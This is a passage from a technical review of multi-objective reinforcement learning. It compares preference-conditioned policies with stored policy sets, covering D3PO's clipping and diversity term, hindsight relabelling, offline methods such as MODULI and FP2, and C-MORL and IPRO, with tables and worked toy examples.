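The clipping rule limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data. Let $\rho$ be the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. PPO maximises

$$L(A)=\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

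where clip replaces any $\rho$ outside the range by the nearest end of the range. D3PO uses $\epsilon=0.2$. Once an action has become more than 20% likelier, a positive advantage gives no further push, while a negative advantage still pushes the probability back down. Early weighting uses $L\big(\sum_i w_iA_i\big)$, and D3PO uses $\sum_i w_iL(A_i)$.

When $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, clipping has no effect, and Ambadkar and colleagues prove that both formulas give the same gradient. Apart from the rescaling, D3PO's order therefore matters only for actions whose $\rho$ is outside this range and that help one objective while hurting another. The table shows the resulting push on $\rho$ for a user with equal weights when $\rho$ is above 1.2. The first row is Ambadkar and colleagues' example.

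| Advantages | Weighted sum | Push with early weighting | Push with late weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −0.9 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
| +1 and −0.1 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
| +0.2 and −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Ambadkar and colleagues describe the first row as a valid learning signal that early weighting erases. However, late weighting lowers the probability of the actions in both rows, even though the first is slightly good for this user and the second is clearly good. In every such case, the extra push moves the probability back towards the permitted range. Late weighting therefore limits large policy changes more strongly, which could well make training more stable, but that is a different benefit from recovering lost information.

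The rescaling also changes the effective weights on the objectives. If the advantages on objective 1 are typically ten times as large as those on objective 2, dividing each by its typical size turns equal weights into weights of about 1 to 10 on the original rewards. Users who meant their weights to apply to the original rewards would then get a policy trained for different weights.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Ambadkar and colleagues compared early weighting, early weighting with rescaled advantages, and full late weighting, which adds separate clipping. They used 1.5 million training steps and five random seeds. On a simulated humanoid, expected utility rose from 287 to 401 with rescaling and then to 511 with separate clipping. Rescaling therefore contributed slightly more on this task (114 points against 110), although they attribute most of the improvement to separate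 clipping. On a four-legged robot, separate clipping accounted for 39 of the 43 points gained. On a one-legged hopper, all three versions scored within 9 points of each other.

### Testing the order of operations on humanoids

*One Policy, Many Styles*, from October 2026, tests the same question independently. A simulated humanoid has to walk in a given direction while a user sets five style weights, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The study compares four ways to combine the objectives. The first combines them in the reward, so neither the critic nor the advantage keeps them separate. The second combines the advantages before clipping. The third clips each objective's loss separately and then combines the losses, as D3PO does. The fourth also clips separately but then applies PCGrad, which removes from each objective's gradient the part that opposes another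 objective's gradient.

Each variant trained for 1.2 billion steps with three seeds. The table shows results for ProtoMotions, the first of the study's two simulation frameworks. "Response" is how much an objective improves per unit increase in its own weight, and "leakage" is how much the other objectives change at the same time.

| Objectives combined at | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Response | Leakage |
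|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.316 | 0.763 | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| Advantage | 0.109 | 0.568 | 0.232 | 0.108 |
| Loss | 0.103 | 0.572 | 0.225 | 0.112 |
| Loss, with PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.558 | 0.233 | 0.114 |

Combining advantages before clipping gave almost the same result here as combining losses after it. Removing the conflict between gradients with PCGrad also made almost no difference, which suggests that opposed gradients were not the main obstacle. In the second framework, MimicKit, expected utility was also similar, at 0.776 for combining advantages before clipping and 0.771 for combining losses after it. In a driving simulator with nine objectives, combining advantages before clipping gave the higher expected utility, 0.634 against 0.586, but the study reports variation only across evaluation seeds for that test.

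This doesn't refute D3PO's ablation, because the humanoid policies trained for 800 times as many steps, had five style objectives plus a fixed task reward, and lacked D3PO's diversity term. Perhaps late weighting mostly speeds up early learning. But the claim that early weighting is the main reason conditioned policies fail now looks too strong.

The largest gap in the table, between combining the rewards and all the other options, is harder to explain. PPO's advantage estimate is a linear function of the rewards and the critic's predictions, so with perfect critics and no rescaling, combining the rewards would give the same result as combining the advantages. The gap must come from something else, such as how easily one critic learns compared with six. The gap also reversed in MimicKit, where combining the rewards gave the lowest hypervolume, 0.238 against 0.298 for advantages. In both frameworks,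 though, combining the rewards caused more leakage, so a user who asks such a policy for a wider step is more likely to get a different arm swing as well.

Ambadkar and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum in PPO with curved utilities, which might reach parts of the front that weighted sums miss. One was log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. It behaved like a weighted sum at mild settings, but at strong settings it emphasized almost only one objective at a time and training became unstable. They attribute this to PPO's clipping range, which is based on the assumption that update size depends only on the advantage.

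### When the network ignores the preference

In mode collapse, a conditioned policy behaves almost the same way whatever preference it receives. This can happen when a compromise does fairly well across preferences, because the network then gains little from using its preference input. In the toy problem, always going straight gives an average utility of 7, while a perfect conditioned policy would average 8.

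Collapse can also affect a single weight. In the ProtoMotions experiment, the policy that combined advantages hardly responded to the weight on smoothness. When *One Policy, Many Styles* compared pairs of settings, the higher smoothness weight produced the smoother motion in only 53% of cases, which is about chance. The same policy responded well to the weight on foot clearance, for which the corresponding figure was 98%.

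D3PO adds a term to the loss that punishes insensitivity to the preference. For each sampled preference $\mathbf{w}$, the algorithm makes a nearby one, $\mathbf{w}'$, by adding a little random noise, and compares what the policy would do in the same state under both:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}')\big)-\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\rVert_1\big)^2\Big]$$

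The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The last part is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. If the weights change from (0.5,0.5) to (0.55,0.45), the sum is 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, the divergence should also be 0.1, and a policy that ignores the change receives a penalty of 0.01. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient, normally 0.01, and adds the result to the PPO loss.

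Ambadkar and colleagues tested the term on the humanoid task, where the objectives are speed and low energy use:

| Version of D3PO | Hypervolume (×10⁵) | Expected utility | Undominated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.76 | 511 | Several |
| No diversity term | 2.32 | 383 | One |
| $\alpha=0$, which penalises any difference | 2.50 | 390 | One |
| $\alpha=10$ | 3.20 | 480 | Several |
| Diversity term kept, early weighting | 1.50 | 287 | One |

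Their expected utility averages what each user receives from the policy, so the fall from 511 to 383 is a real loss to users. The exact strength of the diversity term matters little, since coefficients from 0.01 to 1 all gave an expected utility between 507 and 511. But the last row shows that the term can't prevent the problem on its own. It also made much less difference on the hopper and the four-legged robot, where removing it lowered expected utility by about 2% in each case.

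Ambadkar and colleagues interpret a single undominated result as collapse. It could also mean that the policy behaved differently for different preferences but one result dominated all the others. In that case the network would still be using the preference it was given, and making its behaviour more varied wouldn't necessarily help.

The term also encourages variety whether or not it is useful. In the toy problem, users at $w=0.5$ and $w=0.55$ should both go straight, yet the term penalises a policy that treats them alike. It doesn't depend on the direction of a difference either, so a network that swapped the behaviours at the two extremes could satisfy it perfectly. For a smooth network, the divergence between two nearby preferences shrinks with the square of their distance, whereas the target shrinks in proportion to the distance, so no smooth network can meet the target at every distance.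 Ambadkar and colleagues expect the main PPO objective to override the term when an environment has only a few good behaviours, which seems plausible given the term's coefficient of 0.01.

### Training that drifts onto a few preferences

Algorithms that store old experience in a buffer can lose coverage when they relabel that experience to use it more efficiently. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for agents that have to reach a goal. If the agent ends up in the wrong place, the algorithm relabels that place as the goal, which turns a failure into a valid example of success. The equivalent for a conditioned policy is to replace the preference the agent received with the trade-off it achieved.

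Bonin and colleagues show why this analogy can fail. A hopping robot given a preference for some mix of speed and low energy use might shuffle forward and fall over. The trade-off it achieved would reflect the fall more than any preference, but relabelling trains the critic as if the user had wanted exactly this mix. Many short, failed episodes produce similar labels, so the critic ends up training on a small part of the preference range.

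The damage comes from which preferences remain in the training data, not from changing the preference on a record. Envelope Q-learning also changes it, and Bonin and colleagues found no detectable harm when they relabelled records with random preferences.

Bonin and colleagues first corrected a flaw in the usual labelling formula, which sets negative totals to zero and then scales the rest to sum to one. An objective such as energy cost is always negative, so a robot that earned 3 for speed and −2 for energy would get the label (1,0). On four tasks with such costs, 86 to 100% of the labels either put all the weight on one objective or weighted all objectives equally. They instead rescaled each objective between its lowest and highest values, which removed the harm completely on one task.

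With the corrected formula, they tested four conditioned algorithms on nine robot and control tasks (36 settings), usually with 16 seeds per setting. They measured the change in expected utility as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 settings, by 4 standard deviations in the worst case, and had no clear effect in 16. It raised expected utility in the remaining setting, from 108 to 124.

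The share of records relabelled mattered much more than noise in the labels. On the two-objective hopper, relabelling a quarter or half of the records did no harm, but performance fell by about half a standard deviation at three quarters and by 3.5 standard deviations at 100%. Noisy labels don't explain the harm. Using a less noisy estimate of the achieved trade-off recovered only 7% of the loss on the hopper. In 34 of the 36 settings, the critic's prediction error was smaller on relabelled records than on the originals, so the critic was learning the narrow range well.

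To measure the lost coverage, Bonin and colleagues count a preference as abandoned if its utility drops below 90% of what the same algorithm achieves without relabelling. The abandoned preference mass is the share of preferences that are abandoned. Suppose a toy policy used to produce all three good results and now produces only (10,1). A user with weight $w$ on objective 1 gets $1+9w$, which is less than 90% of the former utility whenever $w$ is below about 0.59. So about 59% of preferences are abandoned, while users who care mostly about objective 1 lose little or nothing.

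In the harmed settings, relabelling abandoned 69% of preferences on average. The share of abandoned preferences tracked the harm better than the number of different trade-offs a policy offers. In one badly harmed setting, the policy still offered varied trade-offs, but all of them had become worse, and the abandoned share was 100%. Bonin and colleagues calculate this share from the saved front of each run, so it would miss a policy that produces good results but gives them to the wrong users.

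Their repair is to move each label only part of the way towards the achieved trade-off:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}}=0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}}+0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}$$

In the extreme case where the agent always achieves (1,0), full relabelling would turn every label into $w=1$. With the mixture, requests between 0 and 1 become labels between 0.25 and 1, which still cover three quarters of the range. This mixture restored 16 of the 19 harmed settings and cut the abandoned share in the harmed settings from 69% to 6%. In the other three, the original harm was small. Bonin and colleagues used the same coefficient in every setting, and it caused new harm in only one, a version of a car-on-a-hill task.

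In most settings, however, mixing only restored the algorithm's performance to its level without relabelling, which leaving the labels alone would have achieved with less effort. The clearest reason to use the mixture is the result on a four-legged robot, the one setting where relabelling had helped. Mixing increased the benefit there from 1 standard deviation to 2.4.

*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) reports much better results from relabelling. It added relabelled data to CAPQL on six robot tasks, with 300,000 steps and five seeds. Hypervolume rose on five tasks and expected utility on four. On the humanoid, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613. On the simulated cheetah, hypervolume fell by about a third, while expected utility barely changed.

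The two papers conflict less than their main claims suggest. The January method keeps every original record and adds relabelled copies, which make up 30 to 70% of each training batch. That is mostly within the range where Bonin and colleagues found no harm. Many of the added labels are also random preferences close to the requested one, so they broaden the training data instead of narrowing it. Another label, added at the end of each episode, does follow the achieved trade-off, but the method can reject labels that match the episode's return poorly.

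This explains the fivefold gain on the humanoid less well than it explains why the January method did no damage. Bonin and colleagues ran CAPQL on a humanoid task with full relabelling and with the mixture, and saw no effect from either. The nearby labels and the longer training are likely causes of the gain, but the reported results compare plain CAPQL only with all the changes combined. The achieved-trade-off label in the January method may also have the old flaw with costs. The method passes each total through a function that maps large negative numbers to nearly zero, so an objective with large costs gets almost no weight.

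### Preferences missing from recorded data

An agent that learns only from recordings can't try preferences that are missing from them. The usual benchmark for this problem is D4MORL, a collection of recordings from six simulated robot tasks. The recordings show many separate policies, trained with a method called PGMORL, each acting on its own preference. In the "Expert" data the policies act normally, and in the "Amateur" data some of their actions are perturbed.

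Some gaps in this data are natural. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) notes that certain preferences are unattainable in some tasks. The hopper, for example, can't satisfy a preference that puts all the weight on running, because it has to jump to run. Yuan and colleagues created further gaps by deleting 30% of the recordings. They sorted the recordings by the weight on the first objective, then cut out three blocks for the Shattered datasets and 15% from each end for the Narrow ones.

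MODULI uses a diffusion model to generate a plan, which is a sequence of future states. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic plan remains. It takes the preference and a target return as inputs. A separate network predicts which action leads from the current state to the next one in the plan.

A policy usually can't achieve the highest recorded value on every objective at once, so those values make a poor target return. Yuan and colleagues therefore score each recording against others with almost the same preference. A score of 1 on every objective is then a realistic target, meaning "as good as the best recordings for this kind of user". With the simpler scoring, hypervolume on the two-legged walker fell from 5.20 to 2.70.

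This wasn't enough for missing preferences. Given one, the model tended to copy the behaviour of the nearest recorded preference. Yuan and colleagues added a second network, the slider, which learns how the first network's output $\varepsilon$ changes when the preference changes a little:

$$\text{slider}(\mathbf{w})\approx\frac{\varepsilon(\mathbf{w}+\Delta\mathbf{w})-\varepsilon(\mathbf{w}-\Delta\mathbf{w})}{2\Delta\mathbf{w}}$$

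For a preference missing from the data, MODULI starts from the nearest recorded preference and adds the slider's output multiplied by the distance between the two. For example, if a swimming robot's movements get steadily larger as the weight on speed rises, the slider continues this trend to weights beyond those in the data.

Such an extension works only if behaviour changes gradually. If the recordings in the toy problem cover only $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, everyone in them goes straight, so the slider has no trend to continue. No method could learn from these recordings that going left twice gives (10,1).

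For missing preferences, Yuan and colleagues measured how far the results were from the best return predicted by a separate network trained on the complete Expert data. Lower values are better. The baseline is MORvS, a simpler conditioned method that learns to imitate recordings with a given preference and return.

| Task | Gaps inside the range: MORvS | Gaps inside the range: MODULI | Missing ends: MORvS | Missing ends: MODULI |
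|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Walker | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1.60 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.38 |

MODULI did better on every task when the gaps were inside the recorded range, but it did worse on both hopper tasks when the ends were missing. Much of this difference doesn't show up in hypervolume. On the walker with internal gaps, MORvS scored 5.14 and MODULI 5.20, a difference of about 1%, but their errors at the missing preferences differed by a factor of four. Yuan and colleagues themselves describe MODULI's extension beyond the ends of the data as slight.

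A more recent method, FP2, trains in a different order. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the Yang and Sun behind Envelope Q-learning) first train a large generative model on all the remaining recordings, then continue training on the best ones. These are the recordings that no other recording dominates, plus those that are undominated once the first group is set aside. Across 36 comparisons, FP2's median gain over MODULI was 1% in hypervolume and 29% in sparsity. The gain was largest on the three-objective hopper with missing ends.

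They also measured how well the results match what the user asked for, using an alignment score that compares the direction of the achieved result with that of a reference result for the same preference. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two directions are at right angles. On the hopper with internal gaps, FP2 had the highest hypervolume but an alignment score of only 0.56, and MODULI scored 0.43. These policies could produce good trade-offs, but often not for the users who wanted them. Before the second stage, which was extra training on the best recordings, FP2 had a slightly lower hypervolume and an alignment score of 0.92, so that stage seems to have done more harm than good on this robot.

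The most direct repair is to obtain some recordings for the missing preferences. Yang, Sun and colleagues gave FP2 good recordings from the deleted blocks and trained it for another 1,000 steps. Within those blocks, hypervolume rose from 5.70 to 5.83 on the ant and from 4.87 to 5.05 on the walker, and alignment on the ant improved from 0.85 to 0.91. On the hopper, alignment improved only from 0.54 to 0.60, and hypervolume fell slightly. A new network trained for 1,000 steps on those recordings alone had a lower hypervolume than FP2 on all six tasks, so FP2's earlier training on other preferences did help.

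## How does a stored set of policies serve an unseen preference?

Unlike these repairs, a policy set lets a user know in advance what result a given preference will bring, because the system measures each policy before storing it.

### The selection rule

Let $\Pi$ be the stored policies and $\hat{\mathbf{V}}^{\pi}$ the measured return vector of policy $\pi$. A user with preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ gets

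$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{V}}^{\pi}$$

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues call this the set-max policy in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021). Liu and colleagues use the same name in C-MORL, their method for building policy sets.

A stored set of policies can serve a new preference without retraining because each policy behaves the same way for every user. A policy's average return on each objective is fixed, and a preference changes only how much each return counts. With 200 policies and three objectives, serving a new user takes 600 multiplications and a search for the policy with the largest weighted total.

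The stored vectors also work with other utility formulas. Among the three good routes in the toy problem, a user who requires at least 4 on each objective would get the straight route, with (7,7). But the vectors are averages, which can mislead a user who needs that minimum in every episode. A policy that tosses a coin between left-left and right-right has a return vector of (5.5,5.5), which meets the minimum on average, but every episode leaves one objective at 1.

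### What the rule guarantees

If the measurements are accurate and all the user's weights are positive, no other policy in the set dominates the chosen one. To see why, suppose that a stored return vector $\mathbf{V}'$ dominated the chosen $\mathbf{V}$. It would be at least as good on every objective and better on some objective $j$, so

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}'-\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}\;\ge\;w_j\,(V'_j-V_j)\;>\;0$$

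and the rule would have chosen $\mathbf{V}'$ instead. Miettinen gives this proof for weighted sums in general in a 1994 survey of multi-objective optimisation. The argument applies to whatever collection one maximises over. Maximising over all achievable policies would give a Pareto-optimal result, but the selection rule maximises only over the stored ones.

If an objective has a weight of zero, the rule can choose a dominated policy, because a shortfall on that objective does not lower utility. C-MORL prevents this by deleting dominated policies from the set beforehand.

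This guarantee is weak on its own. A set containing only the left-right route satisfies it, because the set has no other policy to dominate (2,2). A more useful property is that adding a policy can't make any user worse off, since the maximum of a longer list is never lower. With a conditioned policy, however, an update for one preference can harm users with other preferences, because all preferences share the parameters it changes.

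### The same two training preferences

The conditioned policy that returned (3.75,3.75) at $w=0.5$ had trained on $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$. A policy set trained on the same two preferences contains right-right, which returns (1,10), and left-left, which returns (10,1). The table compares the two designs for users with $w$ up to 0.5; the results for higher $w$ mirror these.

| User's $w$ | Stored route chosen | Utility from the set | Best achievable utility | Utility loss, policy set | Utility loss, conditioned policy |
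|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Right-right | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Right-right | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | Right-right | 6.4 | 7 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | Either | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

At $w=0.5$ the set offers a Pareto-optimal result, but the user loses 1.5, almost half the loss with the conditioned policy. Avoiding dominated results therefore isn't enough to serve a user well.

Training a third policy at $w=0.5$ adds the straight route and completes the set, so no user loses anything. Any training preference between 1/3 and 2/3 would have done the same. Training it at $w=0.7$ would only have repeated the route that goes left twice.

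### Gaps in the set

In a real problem nobody knows where the missing policies are, but we can bound how much utility is lost by not having them. Each policy's utility is a straight line as a function of $w$, and the best achievable utility at each $w$ is the highest of these lines. The best achievable utility is therefore convex, so between two preferences it can't rise above the straight line connecting its values at those preferences.

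The best utility is 8.2 at both $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$, so it is at most 8.2 at $w=0.5$. The two-policy set gives 5.5 there, so the loss is at most 2.7. After the run at $w=0.5$ finds a utility of 7, the largest possible loss between $w=0.2$ and $w=0.5$ is about 0.67, at $w=1/3$. If another run at $w=1/3$ finds nothing better than 7, the set is complete between $w=0.2$ and $w=0.5$. These results assume that every run finds the best policy for its training preference.

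### Policies that nobody found

Training doesn't always find the best policy. Miettinen notes that standard optimisation routines find only local optima, and the same is true of training a neural network. Suppose the run at $w=0.5$ stops too early, with a policy that goes straight 80% of the time and otherwise goes left and then right. Its return vector is (6,6). Neither (10,1) nor (1,10) dominates (6,6), so the policy stays in the set, and the user at $w=0.5$ gets it. But (7,7) dominates (6,6), so a policy set can also return a dominated result for an unseen preference.

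Liu and colleagues describe the multi-policy approach as giving a set of exclusively Pareto-optimal solutions, but these are Pareto-optimal only relative to the other policies found. They contrast it with Q-Pensieve, a preference-conditioned method that they ran at evenly spaced preferences on a simulated four-legged robot with three objectives. Most of those preferences led to results that were dominated by Q-Pensieve's other results. The comparison is bound to favour the policy set, because C-MORL, the multi-policy method, discards its dominated policies before any user arrives. It still shows a real advantage, since a Q-Pensieve user with one of those preferences would have received the dominated result.

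### Noisy measurements

Liu and colleagues assume that the return vectors are observable. In practice, one estimates them by running each policy for a limited number of episodes. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return on each objective, every estimated utility is also within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility, because the weights sum to one. The chosen policy's utility is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy in the set. The loss reaches $2\varepsilon$ when the estimated utility is $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one.

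For example, a user at $w=0.6$ should go straight, for a utility of 7, because left-left would give only 6.4. If a few lucky episodes make the estimated return of left-left (11.6,1), its estimated utility is 7.36, so the system chooses it and the user loses 0.6 in utility.

Large sets make such luck more likely. Suppose that 100 stored policies are all worth 7 to a user and that the measurement errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 9.5 on average, but the user still gets 7. If a researcher uses the same estimates both to choose policies and to score the set, the reported expected utility will also be too high. Measuring the leading candidates again in fresh episodes gives an unbiased estimate of what the user will get. Noise can also make an inferior policy appear to dominate a good one, and if the good one is deleted as a result, measuring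 the remaining policies again won't recover it.

### Deciding where to train next

Zahavy and colleagues build a set of policies in rounds. In each round, they find the weights at which the current set does worst, train a new policy for those weights and add it to the set. Finding these weights is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves easily. They stop when the new policy no longer helps, and they prove that the worst-case utility rises in every round until then.

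In the toy problem, the set with left-left and right-right has its lowest utility at $w=0.5$, so the next policy added goes straight, which completes the set. But users don't always lose the most where utility is lowest. Suppose the set starts with only the straight route and the procedure considers only preference vectors. Every user then gets 7. No new policy can raise the utility at $w=0.5$, so the worst case can't improve and the procedure stops, leaving a user at $w=0$ with 7 instead of 10.

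PG-MORL, the method behind the D4MORL recordings, instead predicts where further training would improve the front. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, begin by training several policies at evenly spaced weights. For each policy and each objective $j$, they then fit a curve to earlier training results from policies with similar returns:

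$$\Delta_j(w_j)=A\,\frac{e^{a(w_j-b)}-1}{e^{a(w_j-b)}+1}+c$$

This predicts how much objective $j$ will change if the policy trains for a fixed number of further iterations with weight $w_j$ on that objective. The constants $A$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the fit. Xu and colleagues use an S-shaped curve because they expect more weight on an objective to improve it more, but only up to a limit.

The algorithm considers many pairs of a policy and a preference vector. It picks the pair whose predicted result would most improve a combination of hypervolume and sparsity, adds that prediction to a provisional front and picks the next pair. After choosing enough pairs, it trains on them and stores every undominated policy, including intermediate ones. Liu and colleagues object that the method depends heavily on the accuracy of its predictions.

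Xu and colleagues also found that the parameters of the stored networks fell into separate families, each covering its own segment of the front. They conclude that one continuous family can't represent the whole front effectively, which fits the earlier finding that the best behaviour can shift abruptly as the weights change. Within a family, they averaged the parameters of neighbouring networks to get results between the stored ones, and this worked well in their tests. But an averaged network is a new policy, and the selection rule isn't reliable for it until someone has measured its return.

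### How C-MORL fills the gaps

C-MORL needs no prediction model. It works in five steps:

1. **Initialisation.** The algorithm trains a few policies with PPO, each at its own fixed preference, and also saves intermediate versions.
2. **Selection.** It removes dominated policies and selects several of the rest, usually five or six. These include the best policy for each objective and those with the largest gaps around them.
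3. **Extension.** For each selected policy and each objective, it makes a copy and trains it to raise that objective while keeping the others above set minimums. It stores the new policy and its return vector after every step.
4. **Repetition.** After a fixed number of steps, it returns to selection. The robot tasks with two objectives use 60 extension steps in total, and those with three use 100.
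5. **Assignment.** When a user supplies a preference, the selection rule picks a stored policy.

The algorithm measures the gaps by crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the stored values and takes the difference between the neighbours on either side of a policy, divided by the full range of values. The crowding distance is the sum over the objectives:

$$D=\sum_i\frac{V_i^{\text{above}}-V_i^{\text{below}}}{V_i^{\max}-V_i^{\min}}$$

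Suppose a set for the toy problem contains (10,1), (9,3), (8.1,4.8) and (1,10). The crowding distance of (9,3) is $1.9/9+3.8/9\approx0.63$, and that of (8.1,4.8) is $8/9+7/9\approx1.67$. The algorithm therefore gives priority to extending (8.1,4.8), which is next to the large gap. On the four-legged robot with three objectives, this kind of selection gave an expected utility of 257, against 251 for random selection. With three runs of each and standard deviations of 5 and 13, this is weak evidence that the selection method matters.

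To raise objective $l$, each extension step looks for

$$\pi_{r+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{V_l^{\pi}\;:\;V_i^{\pi}\ge\beta\,V_i^{\pi_r}\ \text{for all } i\ne l\Big\}$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy from the previous step and $\beta=0.9$. The other objectives may therefore fall by 10% in each step. Because the minimum depends on the latest policy, these losses add up, and a policy can move far along the front.

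The toy problem illustrates this if the agent may randomise. The algorithm starts from left-left and raises objective 2. The first step requires objective 1 to stay at or above 9, and the best result is (9,3), from going straight a third of the time and left twice otherwise. Further steps give (8.1,4.8), (7.29,6.42) and (6.56,7.22). At $w=0.5$, the last point is worth 6.89 to the user, which reduces the loss from 1.5 to 0.11. The remaining loss arises because the algorithm does not store (7,7), which lies between the last two points.

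If the agent may not randomise, the extension fails at once because no policy other than left-left gives at least 9 on objective 1. Neural network policies can usually change in small steps, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in some benchmarks the extension doesn't move policies far enough towards certain objectives, which leaves parts of the front unexplored.

Multiplying by 0.9 also makes sense only for positive returns. If a policy's return for energy use is −100, the minimum becomes −90, which the policy itself doesn't meet. Objectives with negative returns need a constant added to their rewards or a different rule. The choice of $\beta$ seems to matter little among positive values. On the four-legged robot with two objectives, values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave expected utilities of 424, 423 and 427, with standard deviations above 20.

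To enforce the minimums, Liu and colleagues add a term to the PPO objective for each of the other objectives:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\big(V_i^{\pi}-\beta V_i^{\pi_r}\big)$$

This term falls towards minus infinity as the return approaches its lower limit, which keeps the policy away from that limit. With exact optimisation, the term provably lowers the objective being raised by at most $(n-1)/t$, where $n$ is the number of objectives. For two objectives and $t=20$, the value used, the reduction is at most 0.05. Errors in training a neural network add to this reduction.

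### What Proposition 4.3 proves

An extension step raises one objective subject to a minimum value for each of the others. Liu and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 compares each minimum with the stored set's next value below the starting policy's value for that objective. If every minimum is at least as high as that next lower value, the proposition states that the optimal solution to the constrained problem is Pareto-optimal.

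The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a stored policy $B$ dominates the new policy. The new policy is at least as good as the starting policy on the raised objective, so $B$ is too. Since $B$ doesn't dominate the starting policy, it must be worse on some other objective. On that objective, $B$ is still at least as good as the new policy, which meets the minimum. $B$'s value there must therefore lie between the starting policy's value and the next lower stored value, but no stored policy has a value in that range, apart from possible ties.

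This rules out only policies already in the set. An undiscovered policy can have any value, including one in that interval. Suppose the set contains all three good routes and the algorithm extends the straight route to raise objective 1, with a minimum of 2 on objective 2. The next lower stored value is 1, so the condition holds. If training stops at (8,2), no stored route dominates the result, but going left twice with probability 5/6 and straight otherwise gives (9.5,2), which dominates it.

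If training did reach the true optimum, the condition would hardly be needed. Whatever the minimums are, a policy that was better on every objective would also meet them and would score higher on the raised objective, so it would have been the optimum instead. The only case this doesn't rule out is an undiscovered policy that ties on the raised objective and is better on another, and the proposition's proof doesn't rule that out either.

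C-MORL doesn't apply the condition. Liu and colleagues call it impractical because it may exclude good policies and requires comparing the returns of all policies at every step, so they use the 10% rule instead. When neighbouring policies are less than 10% apart, this rule allows larger losses than the proposition does. A new policy may then be worse than a stored one, and if so, the next selection step removes it.

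### Bounding what is missing

For small problems, it is possible to find a complete set. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* shows that neighbouring corners of the front almost always correspond to policies that differ in only one state. An algorithm can therefore find one corner and follow the edges to the others. In the toy problem, changing only the first move turns left-left into the straight route.

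For larger problems, *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPRO, a method that tracks how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal result could be from the stored ones. IPRO gives a solver a target return vector. The solver looks for a policy that beats the target on every objective and that no achievable policy beats on every objective. It returns such a policy or reports that none exists.

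Suppose the agent in the toy problem cannot randomise. IPRO first maximises each objective separately and finds (10,1) and (1,10). No result can exceed 10 on either objective, so an undiscovered one could be as good as (10,10). That is 9 away from the nearest stored result, measured by the largest difference on any objective. IPRO then searches for a policy better than (1,1) on both objectives and finds (7,7). Since nothing beats (7,7) on both objectives, any undiscovered result is at most as good as (7,10) or (10,7), and the distance falls to 3. Two more searches, for something better than (1,7) and something better than (7,1), find nothing. The distance is now zero, which proves the set is complete.

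IPRO also finds results that don't maximize any weighted sum of the objectives, such as the straight route if it gave only (5,5). That route would still satisfy the user who insists on at least 4 on each objective.

However, the proof depends on the solver, and reinforcement learning can miss a policy that exists. IPRO would then wrongly rule out part of the objective space. Röpke and colleagues let IPRO backtrack when a later result contradicts an earlier search, but if none does, the mistake remains and the calculated distance is too small.

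## What does each design cost in training and coverage?

A policy set serves a new user well only if it contains a policy close to the one that user needs, so the training and memory it requires depend on how many policies that takes. A conditioned policy is a single policy, but its training must still cover the whole range of preferences. Supporters of each design say the other scales badly. Liu and colleagues object that the space of preferences a conditioned policy must learn grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues object to the memory and separate training data that a set requires.

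### What a user loses with a neighbour's policy

Let $\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w})$ be the return vector of the best policy for preference $\mathbf{w}$. If a user with this preference instead gets the policy that is best for another preference $\mathbf{w}'$, the utility loss is

$$L=\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w})-\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w}')\big)$$

At $\mathbf{w}'$, the policy for $\mathbf{w}'$ is at least as good as any other, so $\mathbf{w}'\cdot(\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w}')-\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w}))$ is zero or more. Adding this amount to the loss therefore gives an upper bound:

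$$L\;\le\;(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}')\cdot\big(\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w})-\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{w}')\big)$$

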